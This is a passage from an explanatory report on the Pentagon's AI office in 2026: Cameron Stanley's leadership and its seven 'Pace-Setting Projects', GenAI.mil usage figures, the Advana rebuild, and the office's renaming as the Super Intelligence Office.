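His explanation differs from the one staff gave in May, when they blamed the workforce cuts as well as personal choice. Both explanations may be partly true. Engineers do leave places where nothing gets released, but several of those who left had worked on the experiments behind CJADC2's first usable version. Michael was now on what he called a "recruiting binge" and set aside time each week to contact candidates, though he acknowledged that private companies could pay them far more.

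### Stanley's programme

Mapes ran the office until Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as its next chief on 12 January 2026. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon names Cameron Stanley next AI chief*, and had earlier helped to build Project Maven. A new AI strategy issued that month gave the office seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which follow Michael's three groups:

| Area | Project | Purpose |
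|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Teams of people and machines |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents inside command systems such as Maven |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation and testing |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence into usable capabilities sooner |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence through changing, measurable pressure |
| Office work | GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all staff |
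| Office work | Enterprise Agents | Methods for building and deploying agents |

Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth also set deadlines. Stanley had 30 days to define measures of how fast each project was reaching users, and then had to report at least monthly. The services had 30 days to send the CDAO catalogues of their data. A team in Michael's office could waive any rule not set by statute and take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Earlier chiefs had lacked this kind of leverage over the services, but it came from Hegseth and Michael, and the office would depend on their continued interest.

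In the same speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that staff used securely and within the law. This definition kept the legal and some of the technical safeguards that Matty had cited to Congress, but it did not include ethics as a separate element. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department was "blowing up".

In March Stanley said he was moving the office from strategic enablement to delivery, and that tools that had sometimes taken two or three years should take a few months. His method was to release something that worked about 80% of the way, let users complain and keep fixing it. GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026) traced this method to his time on Project Maven. It is a good way to develop a tool for writing memos, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but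 it needs much more care in a command system, where users may not notice an error until after they have acted on it.

Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The department added a tool called Agent Builder in early March, and staff used it to make about 8,000 agents in 48 hours, 20,000 in two weeks and 100,000 by April. Michael's deputy estimated in September that half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count from Stanley that exceeded the deputy's total of everyone who had ever used the site. The two officials spoke within days of each other, so at least one figure must be wrong or they must count different things.

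Neither figure measures how useful the site is. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to connect GenAI.mil to other software or an email inbox, or to build agents, although Agent Builder had been open for six months. Another official used the site for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not first run through AI. Stanley worried about computing power. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," he said, and he wanted smaller models suited to each task. He nonetheless rejected calls to slow AI development, describing a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

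The office also rebuilt Advana, which became the War Data Platform (President Trump had rebranded the Defense Department as the Department of War in 2025). Mapes said Advana had collected many tools that did not serve the whole department, and the office split it into three programmes. Stanley kept the platform's work for the comptroller but wanted it mainly to supply reliable data to the systems troops use. In July 2026 Accenture won a five-year contract worth up to $821 million to support the platform, according to *Cameron Stanley*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government. In September auditors gave the platform's financial controls a clean opinion, Newsroom America reported from a department release. That opinion is useful for the Pentagon's accounts, but it doesn't show whether commanders are getting better data.

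### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, websites and job titles. On 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", and the department promised that existing programmes and contracts would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name does not reflect a technical breakthrough or change existing AI regulations.

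The office became harder to follow. In mid-2026 the CDAO website named several leaders, including a chief of staff and the programme director for Maven Smart System, Colonel Molly Solsbury. By late November the site that replaced it listed only Stanley and Mapes and omitted basic information about the office's priorities and structure. An anonymous source said that Solsbury no longer ran Maven and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

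The department's leaders have told the office to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail", because Congress, companies and troops need to know who is accountable for it. The list of leaders on the office's website was already shrinking in May 2025, during Matty's first weeks.
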